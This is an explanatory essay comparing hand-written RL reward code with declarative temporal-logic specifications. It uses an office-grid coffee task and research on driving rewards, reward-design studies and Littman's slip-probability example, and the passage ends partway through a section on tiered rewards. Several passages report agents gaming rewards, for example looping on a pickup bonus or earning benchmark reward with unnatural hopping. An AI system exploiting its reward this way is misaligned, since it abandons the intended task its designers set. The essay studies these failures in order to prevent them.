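# Why reward code in reinforcement learning grows long and transfers badly, and whether declarative temporal specifications fix it

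## What are reward functions and temporal specifications?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward.

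Outside of games with a built-in score, somebody has to supply the numerical reward. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a household robot, which receives no reward from its environment for picking up dirty socks. People usually write reward code by hand, as a program that computes the reward from states and actions. The alternative is a temporal specification, a statement of which events must, may or must not happen over time, with a precise meaning for every run of the agent. Most researchers who use temporal specifications write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first developed to verify software and hardware systems.

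### States, actions and return

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by five parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent does not know the probabilities and has to learn from experience.

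The same paper uses a small example, an office floor laid out as a grid, which has since become a common test case. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a decoration, and the agent breaks a decoration if it steps on it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 12 by 9 cells, where the state is the agent's position and the four actions are up, down, left and right. If the decorations are potted plants, the coffee task is to collect coffee and then reach the office without stepping on a plant along the way. A successful delivery earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

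A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability for each action. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards from time *t* onwards, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the return:

*G*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ *r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ² *r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …

Parac and colleagues describe a run in which the agent starts in cell (4, 6), moves left to the coffee machine in (3, 6), moves back right, and then moves down twice to the office in (4, 4). It receives the reward of 1 on the fourth move. With γ = 0.9, the return at the start is 0.9³, or about 0.73, whereas a ten-move route would give 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Discounting therefore favours quick routes, and a γ below 1 keeps the return finite when a run never ends. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

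### Why the coffee task needs memory

The reward function of an MDP depends only on the current step. This is the Markov property, and the coffee task breaks it. The run above ends with a move down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), which earns 1. If the agent instead ignores the coffee machine and heads straight down from its starting cell, its last move has the same state, action and next state but should earn 0, so no function of the current step can give the right reward in both runs.

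*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that must travel from one place to another and then return. The right reward at any point along the path depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, but a reward of the form *r*(*s*, *a*) cannot keep track of that. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal name for such problems, non-Markovian reward decision processes. Their reward is a function of the entire history of states and actions, and classical learning methods do not apply to them directly.

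A programmer gets around this with a variable. For the coffee task, a flag is enough:

```
at the start of each run:
    has_coffee = False

after each move to a new cell:
    if the cell holds a plant:               end the run with reward 0
    if the cell holds a coffee machine:      has_coffee = True
    if the cell is the office and has_coffee: end the run with reward 1
    in all other cases:                      reward 0
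```

The flag makes the score correct, but the agent also needs it to choose its actions. In Parac and colleagues' run, the agent stands in cell (4, 6) twice. It should first go left to the coffee, and the second time down to the office. A policy that takes only the position as input must use the same action probabilities both times. So the programmer adds the flag to the state, which turns 108 positions into 216 combinations of position and flag. The reward is Markovian again over these combinations, and ordinary learning algorithms work.

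### Linear temporal logic and the labelling function

An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts. The coffee task needs three: *coffee* (the agent is at a coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *plant* (it is on a plant). A labelling function determines which of these are true at each step. For example, moving left from (4, 6) to (3, 6) produces the label {coffee}, and the whole five-cell run becomes the sequence {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. On a grid, the function looks up the cell. On a physical robot, it would be some kind of detector, which would sometimes make mistakes.

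Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary *and*, *or* and *not*, and with four temporal operators. Let φ and ψ stand for any formulas. At step *i* of a run:

- **next** φ is true if φ is true at step *i* + 1;
- φ **until** ψ is true if ψ is true at some step *j*, now or later, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*;
- **eventually** φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step, which makes it shorthand for "true until φ";
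- **always** φ is true if φ is true now and at every later step, which is the same as "not eventually not φ".

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The original LTL applies to infinite runs. Since training runs usually end, many authors use LTL<sub>f</sub>, a variant for finite runs with the same operators.

A handful of patterns goes a long way. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, restate five familiar test problems of reinforcement learning as formulas:

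| Problem | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mountain car: drive to the top of a hill | eventually *top* |
| Cart pole: keep a pole balanced on a cart | always not *dropped* |
| Taxi: fetch a passenger, then deliver them | eventually (*fetched* and eventually *delivered*) |
| Pendulum: swing it up and hold it there | eventually always *upright* |
| Grid with one bad cell on the way to the goal | (not *bad*) until *goal* |

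The coffee task combines the taxi pattern with the pattern of the bad cell:

**(not plant) until (coffee and ((not plant) until office))**

Under this specification, the agent stays off the plants until it is at a coffee machine, and from then on stays off them until it is at the office. The specification needs no flag because nesting one *until* inside the other fixes the order of events.

The formula with *until* drops the ban on plants once the task is done. The more obvious formula, "(always not plant) and eventually (coffee and eventually office)", would forbid plants even after the delivery on an endless run, so no finite number of steps could establish that the agent had succeeded. Toro Icarte and colleagues used *until* in their 2018 paper to keep their tasks within co-safe LTL, the formulas whose truth a finite number of steps can guarantee. On finite runs the problem does not arise,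 and "always" is a natural choice. Alechina and Logan use it for a larger errand in the same office in *Reward Machines*, a lecture that shares its title with the 2020 paper. The agent has to get coffee and mail in either order, return to the office and stay stopped there, all without touching a decoration. Their formula joins two conditions with *and*. The first is "always not decoration". The second uses *or* to join two chains of nested *eventually* operators, one running from coffee to mail to the office and the other from mail to coffee to the office. At the end of each chain, *next* and *always* together require the agent to stay stopped from the following step onwards.

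### Evaluating the coffee formula by hand

Working from the inside out is easiest. The table covers the run from above and a second run that differs only on step 2, where the agent treads on a plant.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First run: labels** | – | coffee | – | – | office |
| (not plant) until office | true | true | true | true | true |
| coffee and ((not plant) until office) | false | true | false | false | false |
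| **Second run: labels** | – | coffee | plant | – | office |
| (not plant) until office | false | false | false | true | true |
| coffee and ((not plant) until office) | false | false | false | false | false |

In the first run the agent reaches the office on step 4 without meeting a plant, so the inner *until* is true throughout. *Coffee* is true only on step 1, so both conditions hold only there. The outer *until* requires such a step with no plant before it. There is no plant on step 0, so the run satisfies the formula.

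In the second run, the agent visits the office only once, after the plant. The inner *until* is therefore false on step 1, when the agent has just picked up the coffee, and the combined condition is never true, so the run violates the formula. The agent can't fix this by continuing, because any later trip to the coffee machine would also come after the plant.

The agent that walks straight to the office without coffee produces the labels {}, {} and {office}. These do not satisfy the formula, but the agent can still turn back, fetch the coffee and return. Parac and colleagues call such a run "incomplete", and call a run that can no longer satisfy the formula a "dead-end". The pseudocode also ends the run when the agent reaches a plant, but only withholds the reward when it reaches the office without coffee.

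### Satisfaction probability

A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but a policy can produce different runs because its actions or their outcomes may be random. The natural measure of a policy is therefore its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. On the office grid, every move has a certain outcome, so a deterministic policy scores either 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery, a short path beside the plants might score 0.9 and a longer path well clear of them 0.99.

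Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the measure with a choice between two actions, where the specification is "eventually goal". The first action leads immediately to either the goal or a trap, with equal chances, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small chance of moving to the goal at each step. Its satisfaction probability is 1, however small that chance is, because the agent eventually reaches the goal. Unlike the discounted return, the satisfaction probability does not depend on how long the agent waits.

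### Procedural and declarative descriptions

The pseudocode describes the coffee task procedurally. It lists the steps for computing the score, including a variable to update and the order in which to check things. The formula is declarative, meaning it defines a condition that a finished run either meets or fails, without specifying how to check it.

Whoever writes reward code has to choose amounts, such as whether stepping on a plant carries no penalty, as here, or a penalty of ten points. The formula contains no amounts, so plain LTL cannot express that one delivery is worth twice as much as another. Toro Icarte and colleagues cited the ability to reward behaviour to varying degrees as an advantage of their reward machines over LTL. A reward machine is an automaton (a finite set of modes with transitions between them) whose transitions give rewards. It falls between reward code and a formula,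 and Olivieri and colleagues class it as "a programmatic alternative to logic specification" because the user builds the automaton directly. Training from a formula usually still involves numbers, because most methods first translate the formula into a reward.

For a task this small, a few lines of code work about as well as one line of logic, and both rely on the same three detectors. Temporal specifications are meant to help when the task gets harder or the building changes.

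### The two claims

The first claim is that reward code grows long and transfers badly. On length, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani wrote in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that the user has to design a reward function that encodes the entire task, and often has to shape it by hand. Reward shaping means giving extra reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning. The 2025 tutorial attributes the trouble to using the same numbers both to define what the agent should accomplish and to guide it while it learns. On transfer, Littman and colleagues compare the reward function to a program, the MDP to its input and the policy to its output. Ideally, the same program would work on every input, but they say the reward values often have to change when the environment does.

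The second claim is that declarative specifications fix these problems. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) state in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that rewards defined through temporal logic can reduce manual engineering and are easier to interpret and maintain. Littman and colleagues promise specifications that do not depend on the environment. The 2025 tutorial describes logical specifications as "more intuitive and precise" than reward functions.

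The first claim could be true even if the second is false, and the papers that make them support them unevenly. Littman and colleagues back the point about transfer with small worked examples. In much of the other work, the claims are only motivation, and the experiments measure something else. Adalat and Belardinelli, for instance, compared how fast training converged and how much of the task the agent completed, neither of which shows whether a specification is easier to maintain. Calling specifications "intuitive" is a claim about people, and in 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues made "no strong claim" about how easy or hard a lay person would find it to write LTL.

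## Why does reward code grow long?

The seven lines of pseudocode define the coffee task completely. But training is slow when the agent is rewarded only at delivery, and much of what programmers add to reward code is there to get the agent to learn at all.

### Defining the task and guiding the learner

An untrained agent moves mostly at random. On a floor with 108 cells, it will seldom find the coffee machine and then the office without stepping on a plant, so almost every run earns 0 and the rewards don't distinguish good moves from bad ones. The usual remedy is reward shaping. For example, the programmer might add a bonus of 0.2 for reaching the coffee machine, so that the agent can learn the first half of the errand before it ever completes the whole errand.

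The bonus for fetching coffee is not part of the task, since an agent that never delivers the coffee is useless. Yet it goes into the same function as the reward for delivery, and the learning algorithm receives only the total. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues blame this use of one set of numbers both to define the task and to guide learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that has to move boxes safely. Whoever writes its reward function must also decide when to give rewards during the task, how to weigh a collision against a successful movement, and how finely to grade progress. Many of these decisions concern how the robot learns rather than what it should accomplish.

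Textbooks advise that a reward should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, as summarised in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021). That paper reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and finds reward shaping in 13. The shaping encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight, which usually go with good driving but sometimes prevent it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

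For ten of the papers, Knox and colleagues reconstructed the whole reward function, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward, and only two acknowledged the shaping. In one of those two, on a racing game, the researchers observed that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward held them to the middle of the track.

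Mixing requirements with hints for the learning algorithm also makes reward code hard to shorten. A later reader can't tell which lines state a requirement and which were hints for an algorithm that nobody uses any more. Deleting a line might change the task, so it is safer to leave it in.

### Exploits and the patches that follow

The agent can exploit the pickup bonus because it earns the bonus every time it enters the coffee machine's cell. In the run from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, picking up the coffee on the first move and delivering it on the fourth gives a return of 0.2 + 0.9³, or about 0.93. Stepping off the machine and back on forever earns 0.2 on every second move, for a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 1.05, so an agent that maximises its return never delivers the coffee.

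Halving the bonus to 0.1 makes delivery worth more than the loop (0.83 against 0.53), but only for this discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 5.03 and delivery 1.07. The lasting fix is to add a condition that gives the agent the bonus only while `has_coffee` is False.

If the agent then dawdles, the programmer might subtract 0.1 from the reward for each move. The pseudocode runs only after a move to a new cell, so an agent that pushes against a wall would get no penalty. The penalty has to apply to every action instead. Even then, the agent can sometimes get a higher return by ending the run early. For example, an agent might have the coffee, stand next to a plant and need ten moves to reach the office. The discounted reward for the delivery is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and the discounted penalties add up to 0.65, so the return is −0.26. Stepping on the plant ends the run with a return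 of −0.1, so the programmer also has to penalize stepping on it.

In 2019, Jothimurugan and colleagues listed difficulties with building rewards by hand from sub-goals. These include repeated rewards for the same sub-goal, sub-goals that the agent can achieve in several ways, and deciding how much a sub-goal should count against a broken constraint.

A related loophole comes from rewarding movement in the right direction. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a grid where each step towards the goal earns a reward of 1 and any other step earns 0. The return is the number of steps towards the goal, so the agent can increase it without limit by stepping back and forth.

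Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a general repair for loopholes of this kind. It uses a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward of each step. The agent loses by retreating whatever it gained by advancing. If Φ is 0 wherever a run ends, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best. None of the eight driving papers with shaping discussed this or any other guarantee.

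Loopholes also persist in widely used rewards. HumanoidBench is a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots, and each test has its own reward function. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of policies on the walking and crawling tests. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. Two raters is a small number, but the handwritten policies show the loophole without relying on the ratings.

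First drafts of reward code often give too little signal or leave too many loopholes. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that, of the rewards a language-model system called Eureka wrote for 20 robot-hand tasks, 21.2 per cent gave no useful learning signal and 10.4 per cent let agents score highly while failing the task. Drafts with too little signal need more shaping, and those with loopholes need patches.

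### Putting unlike things on one scale

The penalty for the plant needs a size, and the right size depends on every other number in the function. Suppose the floor is slippery and the agent already has the coffee. A short route of four moves succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, and a detour of ten moves succeeds in 99 per cent. All failures are broken plants. Leaving out discounting, and assuming that failed runs last as long as successful ones, the expected returns with a plant penalty *p* are:

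- short route: 0.9 − 0.1*p* − 0.4 = 0.5 − 0.1*p*
- detour: 0.99 − 0.01*p* − 1.0 = −0.01 − 0.01*p*

The detour has the higher return only if *p* is above about 5.7. If moves cost 0.01 instead of 0.1, the detour wins even when broken plants cost nothing. A programmer who cares mainly about the plants might therefore settle on a penalty of 6, and would have to work it out again after any change to the charge for moving. With all the repairs so far, the code looks like this:

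```
at the start of each run:
    has_coffee = False

after each action:
    in all cases:                          add -0.1
    if the cell holds a plant:             add -6 and end the run
    if the cell holds a coffee machine
       and not has_coffee:                 add 0.2, has_coffee = True
    if the cell is the office
       and has_coffee:                     add 1 and end the run
```

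There are still four rules, as in the original, but instead of a single 1 there are now four values that depend on one another.

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, call such weighted-sum rewards "semantically ambiguous" because their meaning depends on the weights. A higher total does not always mean the agent is doing the task better. Finding suitable weights takes repeated training, which is expensive on a physical robot.

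Driving involves far more considerations. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. If the designer leaves one out, the reward doesn't account for it. For example, a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly. Each time somebody notices an omission, the designer adds a term. New terms can also overlap with old ones, as when one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs.

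Knox and colleagues compared two drives to find out what a set of reward weights implies. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. If each stretch of progress earns 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a drive with four good stretches and a crash scores 3, and the parked car scores 0. Nine of the ten reconstructed rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the drive that crashed the higher return. Those seven all contained shaping, and the other two did not. Nine cases from one field are too few to settle the cause, but the pattern fits the complaint about mixing guidance with the task.

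The two rewards that passed still allowed a great deal of risk. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before the return for driving fell below the return for staying parked. Even under the more cautious reward, driving earned the higher return at about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. They concede that a heavy crash penalty can teach an agent never to move while it still drives badly, but they see this as a reason to raise the penalty gradually during training, not to define the task with a low one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison in a metric for practitioners, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours.

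### Keeping track of progress

Longer errands do add lines to the code. If the agent has to bring the mail as well as the coffee, in either order, the code needs a second flag, `has_mail`. The programmer must reset it at the start of each run, write a rule for picking up the mail, stop that rule from giving its bonus repeatedly, and add a condition to the rule for the office. The second flag doubles the agent's combinations of position and flags from 216 to 432. Each further item doubles that number but requires only the same few edits, so the code grows linearly with the number of items.

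Shaping makes the bookkeeping harder. A reward for moving closer to a target has to switch targets from the coffee machine to the office once the agent has the coffee. If the agent can pick up the coffee and mail in either order, the programmer must also decide which it should approach first. A rule such as "nearest first" may steer the agent away from the shortest round trip.

Tasks outside the grid need more than flags. In the 2019 paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a robot that must reach one place and then another while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel in reserve. The reward needs a record of whether the robot has reached the first place, partial credit for getting closer to it, and a way to balance both against avoiding the obstacle and conserving fuel. Li and colleagues describe an agent that uses an oven. It must set the temperature and timer, preheat the oven, open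 the door, put the item in and close the door, and it must not open the door before preheating has finished. They point out that well-known successes with weighted sums, such as a walking humanoid or a robot that twists bottle caps, involved little of this logic.

### What published reward functions look like

The appendix by Knox and colleagues makes it possible to count. Nine of the ten driving rewards are plain sums. Eight of these have between three and five terms, and the ninth has seven. The racing game multiplies the car's speed by an expression for its heading and position on the track. Three of the sums show the range:

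| Task | Terms | Numbers set by hand | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection with a partly blocked view | 3: time, collision, arrival | 3 | 2 |
| Driving in CARLA, a city simulator | 5: progress, speed, damage, overlap with the sidewalk, overlap with the other lane | 5 | 0 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 7: four for how a run ends, three along the way | 8 | 5 |

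The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for arriving. This is the same structure as the repaired coffee code without its pickup bonus. Any of the three reward functions would fit on half a page, but the weights in the CARLA reward range from 0.00002 to 2, a factor of 100,000.

The sums understate the amount of code because their terms depend on other programs. One four-term reward compares the car's speed with a desired speed, which the researchers hard-coded from the positions of traffic lights and obstacles. Two of its other terms measure how far the car has strayed from a path planner's route. The published descriptions are also incomplete, since only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run.

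So these rewards are little evidence that reward code has many lines, though they do contain many numbers that somebody had to find.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had found the numbers. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it, and changed the weights or terms until it drove acceptably. Practitioners in other fields work the same way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

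Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

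The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was a correct solution, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added shaping. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy did not produce the intended behaviour for every placement of the food and water.

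The interviews suggest this happens because most participants (83 per cent) chose the numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 for most steps and never eating, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

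Trial and error also fits the numbers to the algorithm used for testing. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues confirmed the effect by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranking the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A team that changes its algorithm may therefore have to tune the reward again even though the task is the same.

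The study covered one small task, and most of the participants were students. The reward always consisted of four numbers, and half of the participants still got it wrong, so shorter reward code would not have helped them.

Revision does not always make code longer, either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared systems in which a language model writes a reward and then revises it based on the trained agent's behavior. Most of the rewards were weighted sums. Later rounds brought smaller gains, which the researchers attribute to revisions that mainly adjusted coefficients instead of changing the structure. Similarly, three repairs to the coffee code left its number of rules unchanged.

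### Would a formula be shorter?

For the bare coffee task, the formula has little advantage over seven short lines of code. For longer errands, a programmer could write a helper function that means "do these things in this order and avoid that one", and each new errand would then take one line. Such a helper is a small specification language, so careful programmers can get much of the formula's brevity without a formal logic.

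Formulas can grow too, depending on how people write them. The formula by Alechina and Logan for fetching coffee and mail has one chain of *eventually* operators for each order of the two items. In that style, three items would need six chains and four would need 24, while the reward code would need only one flag per item. A better formula avoids this growth by joining one short condition per item with *and*. The condition for coffee is "eventually (coffee and eventually office)", and the conditions for the other items have the same form. The last required office visit then comes after all the pickups.

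Some of the length is shaping, which is still needed when a formula specifies the task. An agent that earns 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise has the same trouble learning as one trained on the original pseudocode. The 2019 system by Jothimurugan and colleagues generates shaping automatically, but for each basic condition the user must supply a function that measures how close the condition is to being true, such as the distance to a target. The system also generates the bookkeeping that someone would otherwise write by hand. From the one-line specification for the robot with the fuel tank, it builds an automaton with four states and four stored numbers. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, object that building this automaton can become very complicated for complex specifications.

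Formulas are also short because they leave things out. The coffee formula has no penalty for time, so it ranks the detour on the slippery floor above the short route, however long the detour is. That suits someone who cares only about the plants. Zhao and Campos, at Microsoft, added *minimize* and *maximize* to their specification language so that it could also cover problems such as maximizing profit while maintaining product quality, which reintroduces quantities.

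Ordinary code can also keep the task separate from guidance. Knox recommends writing the true reward first, as its own function, and then adding shaping in a second function if the agent needs it. For the coffee task, the first function would be the original seven lines and the second would hold the pickup bonus. Anyone could then delete or retune the bonus without changing the definition of the task. A temporal specification enforces this separation, but in code programmers have to maintain it themselves, and the two were not kept separate in the eight driving papers with shaping.

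No study discussed here measured how reward code grows. Knox and colleagues recorded finished rewards from a single field, published between 2017 and 2020, and Booth and colleagues fixed the form of the reward in advance. Testing the claim about length would require following reward functions through their revisions, or having people write the same increasingly difficult tasks both as code and as formulas. A fair comparison of length would count the detectors and the shaping for both the code and the formulas.

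## Why does a reward that works in one environment fail in another?

The repaired coffee code subtracts 6 from the reward when the agent breaks a plant, which is just enough to make the agent take the ten-move detour across the slippery floor. If someone moves a cabinet and the detour grows to twelve moves, the detour's expected return falls from −0.07 to −0.27. The short route stays at −0.1, so the agent goes back to walking past the plants. The penalty would now have to be above 7.9 to make the agent take the detour. The task is the same, but the code no longer produces the behaviour the programmer wanted.

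Whether this is a failure depends on what the 6 means. If a broken plant really is as bad as 60 extra moves, the agent is right to change its route, and the reward has transferred correctly. Littman and colleagues accept this, and consider rewards a good choice when every outcome has a value in one consistent unit, such as time, money or energy. But outcomes like a scuffed wall or a dropped fork have no obvious value in such a unit. The programmer then picks a number because it gives the right behaviour in one building, and it may not do so in the next.

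Their standard is environment independence, meaning that the same task description picks out the intended behaviour in every environment, just as a program should run correctly on every input. They argue that rewards are good for controlling agents but, by this standard, poor for describing tasks, so people should write tasks in another language and translate them into rewards.

### The slip-probability example

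The main evidence is a small decision problem in which an agent chooses once between two actions. The objective is to maximise its chance of reaching a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall.

- Action *a*<sub>1</sub> leads into a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- Action *a*<sub>2</sub> leads to a harmless state and then to the goal, but with slip probability *p* the agent lands in a different bad state and stays there forever.

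The first action never succeeds, because it always passes through a bad state. The second, *a*<sub>2</sub>, succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so it is the right choice whenever *p* is below 1.

Now suppose the agent learns from a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of *r* for every step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Under *a*<sub>1</sub>, it pays *r* on the first step and earns the goal reward on the second:

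return of *a*<sub>1</sub> = −*r* + 0.8

Under *a*<sub>2</sub>, it earns the same discounted 0.8 if it doesn't slip. If it slips, it pays *r* on every step from then on, which adds up to *r*(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5*r*. The expected return is:

return of *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8(1 − *p*) − 5*pr*

The agent prefers *a*<sub>2</sub> if the second return is larger, which simplifies to:

***r*(1 − 5*p*) > 0.8*p***

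With a slip probability of 0.1, the inequality becomes 0.5*r* > 0.08, so any penalty above 0.16 works. With a slip probability of 0.15, the penalty must exceed 0.48. At 0.2, the left side is zero and no penalty works. Above 0.2, the left side is negative for every positive *r*, so raising the penalty only makes *a*<sub>2</sub> look worse. At *p* = 0.3, the inequality holds only if *r* is below −0.48, and Littman and colleagues point out that this would mean rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

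A reward can fail in a new environment because expected return depends on how often the agent visits each state. Suppose action *a*<sub>1</sub> always leads to one visit to a bad state, while action *a*<sub>2</sub> leads to endless visits with probability *p*, or 5*p* expected visits after discounting. Once *p* passes 0.2, *a*<sub>2</sub> has more expected bad visits than *a*<sub>1</sub>, even though it avoids the bad state entirely with probability 1 − *p* and *a*<sub>1</sub> never does. A penalty per visit can't express a goal that depends only on whether the agent ever visits the bad state.

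Making the agent more far-sighted makes this worse. With discount factor γ, an endless stay counts as 1/(1 − γ) visits, so a positive penalty works only if the slip probability *p* is below 1 − γ. For the common choice of γ = 0.99, no positive penalty works once *p* reaches 1 per cent.

Littman and colleagues call the example "perhaps a bit contrived" and say they have seen the same effect in large, natural problems, but this is the only case they work through. Their claim that no reward function works is too strong, since it assumes the same penalty for every bad state. If the penalty is 1 for the bad state on the way to the goal and 0 for the one where the agent gets stuck, *a*<sub>1</sub> returns −0.2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> returns 0.8(1 − *p*), so the agent chooses correctly at any slip probability. But the programmer has to know where each bad state leads to write that reward, and would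 have to work it out again for every new environment.

### What repairs the example

The specification for this task is "(not *bad*) until *goal*", the pattern from the table of familiar test problems. A run through *a*<sub>1</sub> never satisfies it, and a run through *a*<sub>2</sub> satisfies it with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability therefore chooses *a*<sub>2</sub> for every *p* below 1. (The paper's text names *a*<sub>1</sub> as the action that the formula selects, but this must be a misprint, because its own example requires *a*<sub>2</sub>.)

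Littman and colleagues credit the success to memory. Translating the formula adds a record of whether the agent has met a bad state, so the agent can receive a penalty on the first encounter and none afterwards. On its own, that isn't enough. If the agent pays *r* only once but can still collect the goal reward afterwards, *a*<sub>1</sub> returns −*r* + 0.8 as before, and *a*<sub>2</sub> returns 0.8(1 − *p*) − *pr*. The agent prefers *a*<sub>2</sub> if:

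***r* > 0.8*p* / (1 − *p*)**

This is an improvement, because for each *p* below 1, some penalty now works. A programmer who knows that the slip probability is never above 0.9 could set *r* to 8 and leave it there. But the threshold still depends on *p*, and no single penalty is large enough for every environment.

The dependence disappears if the first bad state ends the run. Then *a*<sub>1</sub> returns −*r*, because the agent never reaches the goal, and *a*<sub>2</sub> returns 0.8(1 − *p*) − *pr*. The return from *a*<sub>2</sub> is larger for every *p* below 1, even if the penalty *r* is 0.

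| Slip probability | Penalty on every bad step | Penalty on the first bad step only | First bad state ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.053 | above 0.042 | any, including 0 |
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.089 | any, including 0 |
| 0.15 | above 0.48 | above 0.14 | any, including 0 |
| 0.2 | none works | above 0.2 | any, including 0 |
| 0.3 | none works | above 0.34 | any, including 0 |
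| 0.9 | none works | above 7.2 | any, including 0 |

The construction Littman and colleagues define later in their paper does end the run. It combines the environment with a small decision process built from the formula, turns every accepting or rejecting state into a dead end, and gives a reward of 1 for acceptance only. So their method works, but for a different reason from the one they give when discussing the example.

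Ordinary code can do the same thing in two lines:

```
after each action:
    if the state is bad:      end the run with reward 0
    if the state is the goal: end the run with reward 1
```

The original seven lines for the coffee task already end the run with reward 0 when the agent steps on a plant. If the run has to continue after a collision, a flag that withholds the goal reward has the same effect. The reward was sensitive to the slip probability because of the penalty per step, and a programmer can avoid that sensitivity without temporal logic.

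The paper's other demonstration also depends on memory. On a grid of 25 cells, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then reach a green cell. Littman and colleagues use one formula to solve the task in two layouts. In the second, a partial wall of blue cells separates red from green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the ban on blue ends once it has reached red. They say a standard reward would struggle here, since both red and green need a positive reward and the agent might sensibly stop at either. That is true of a reward based on position alone, but adding a flag like `has_coffee` solves the problem, and the same code would work in both layouts.

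### How far ordinary rewards can be independent of the environment

Littman later helped to show that a simple kind of reward can carry over between environments. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, consider tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid, where reaching either one ends the run. All other states are background. They recommend any three rewards that satisfy:

*r*<sub>obstacle</sub> < *r*<sub>background</sub> / (1 − γ) < *r*<sub>goal</sub>

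The middle term is the return from wandering through background states forever. Reaching the goal must give a higher return than this, and hitting an obstacle must give a lower one.

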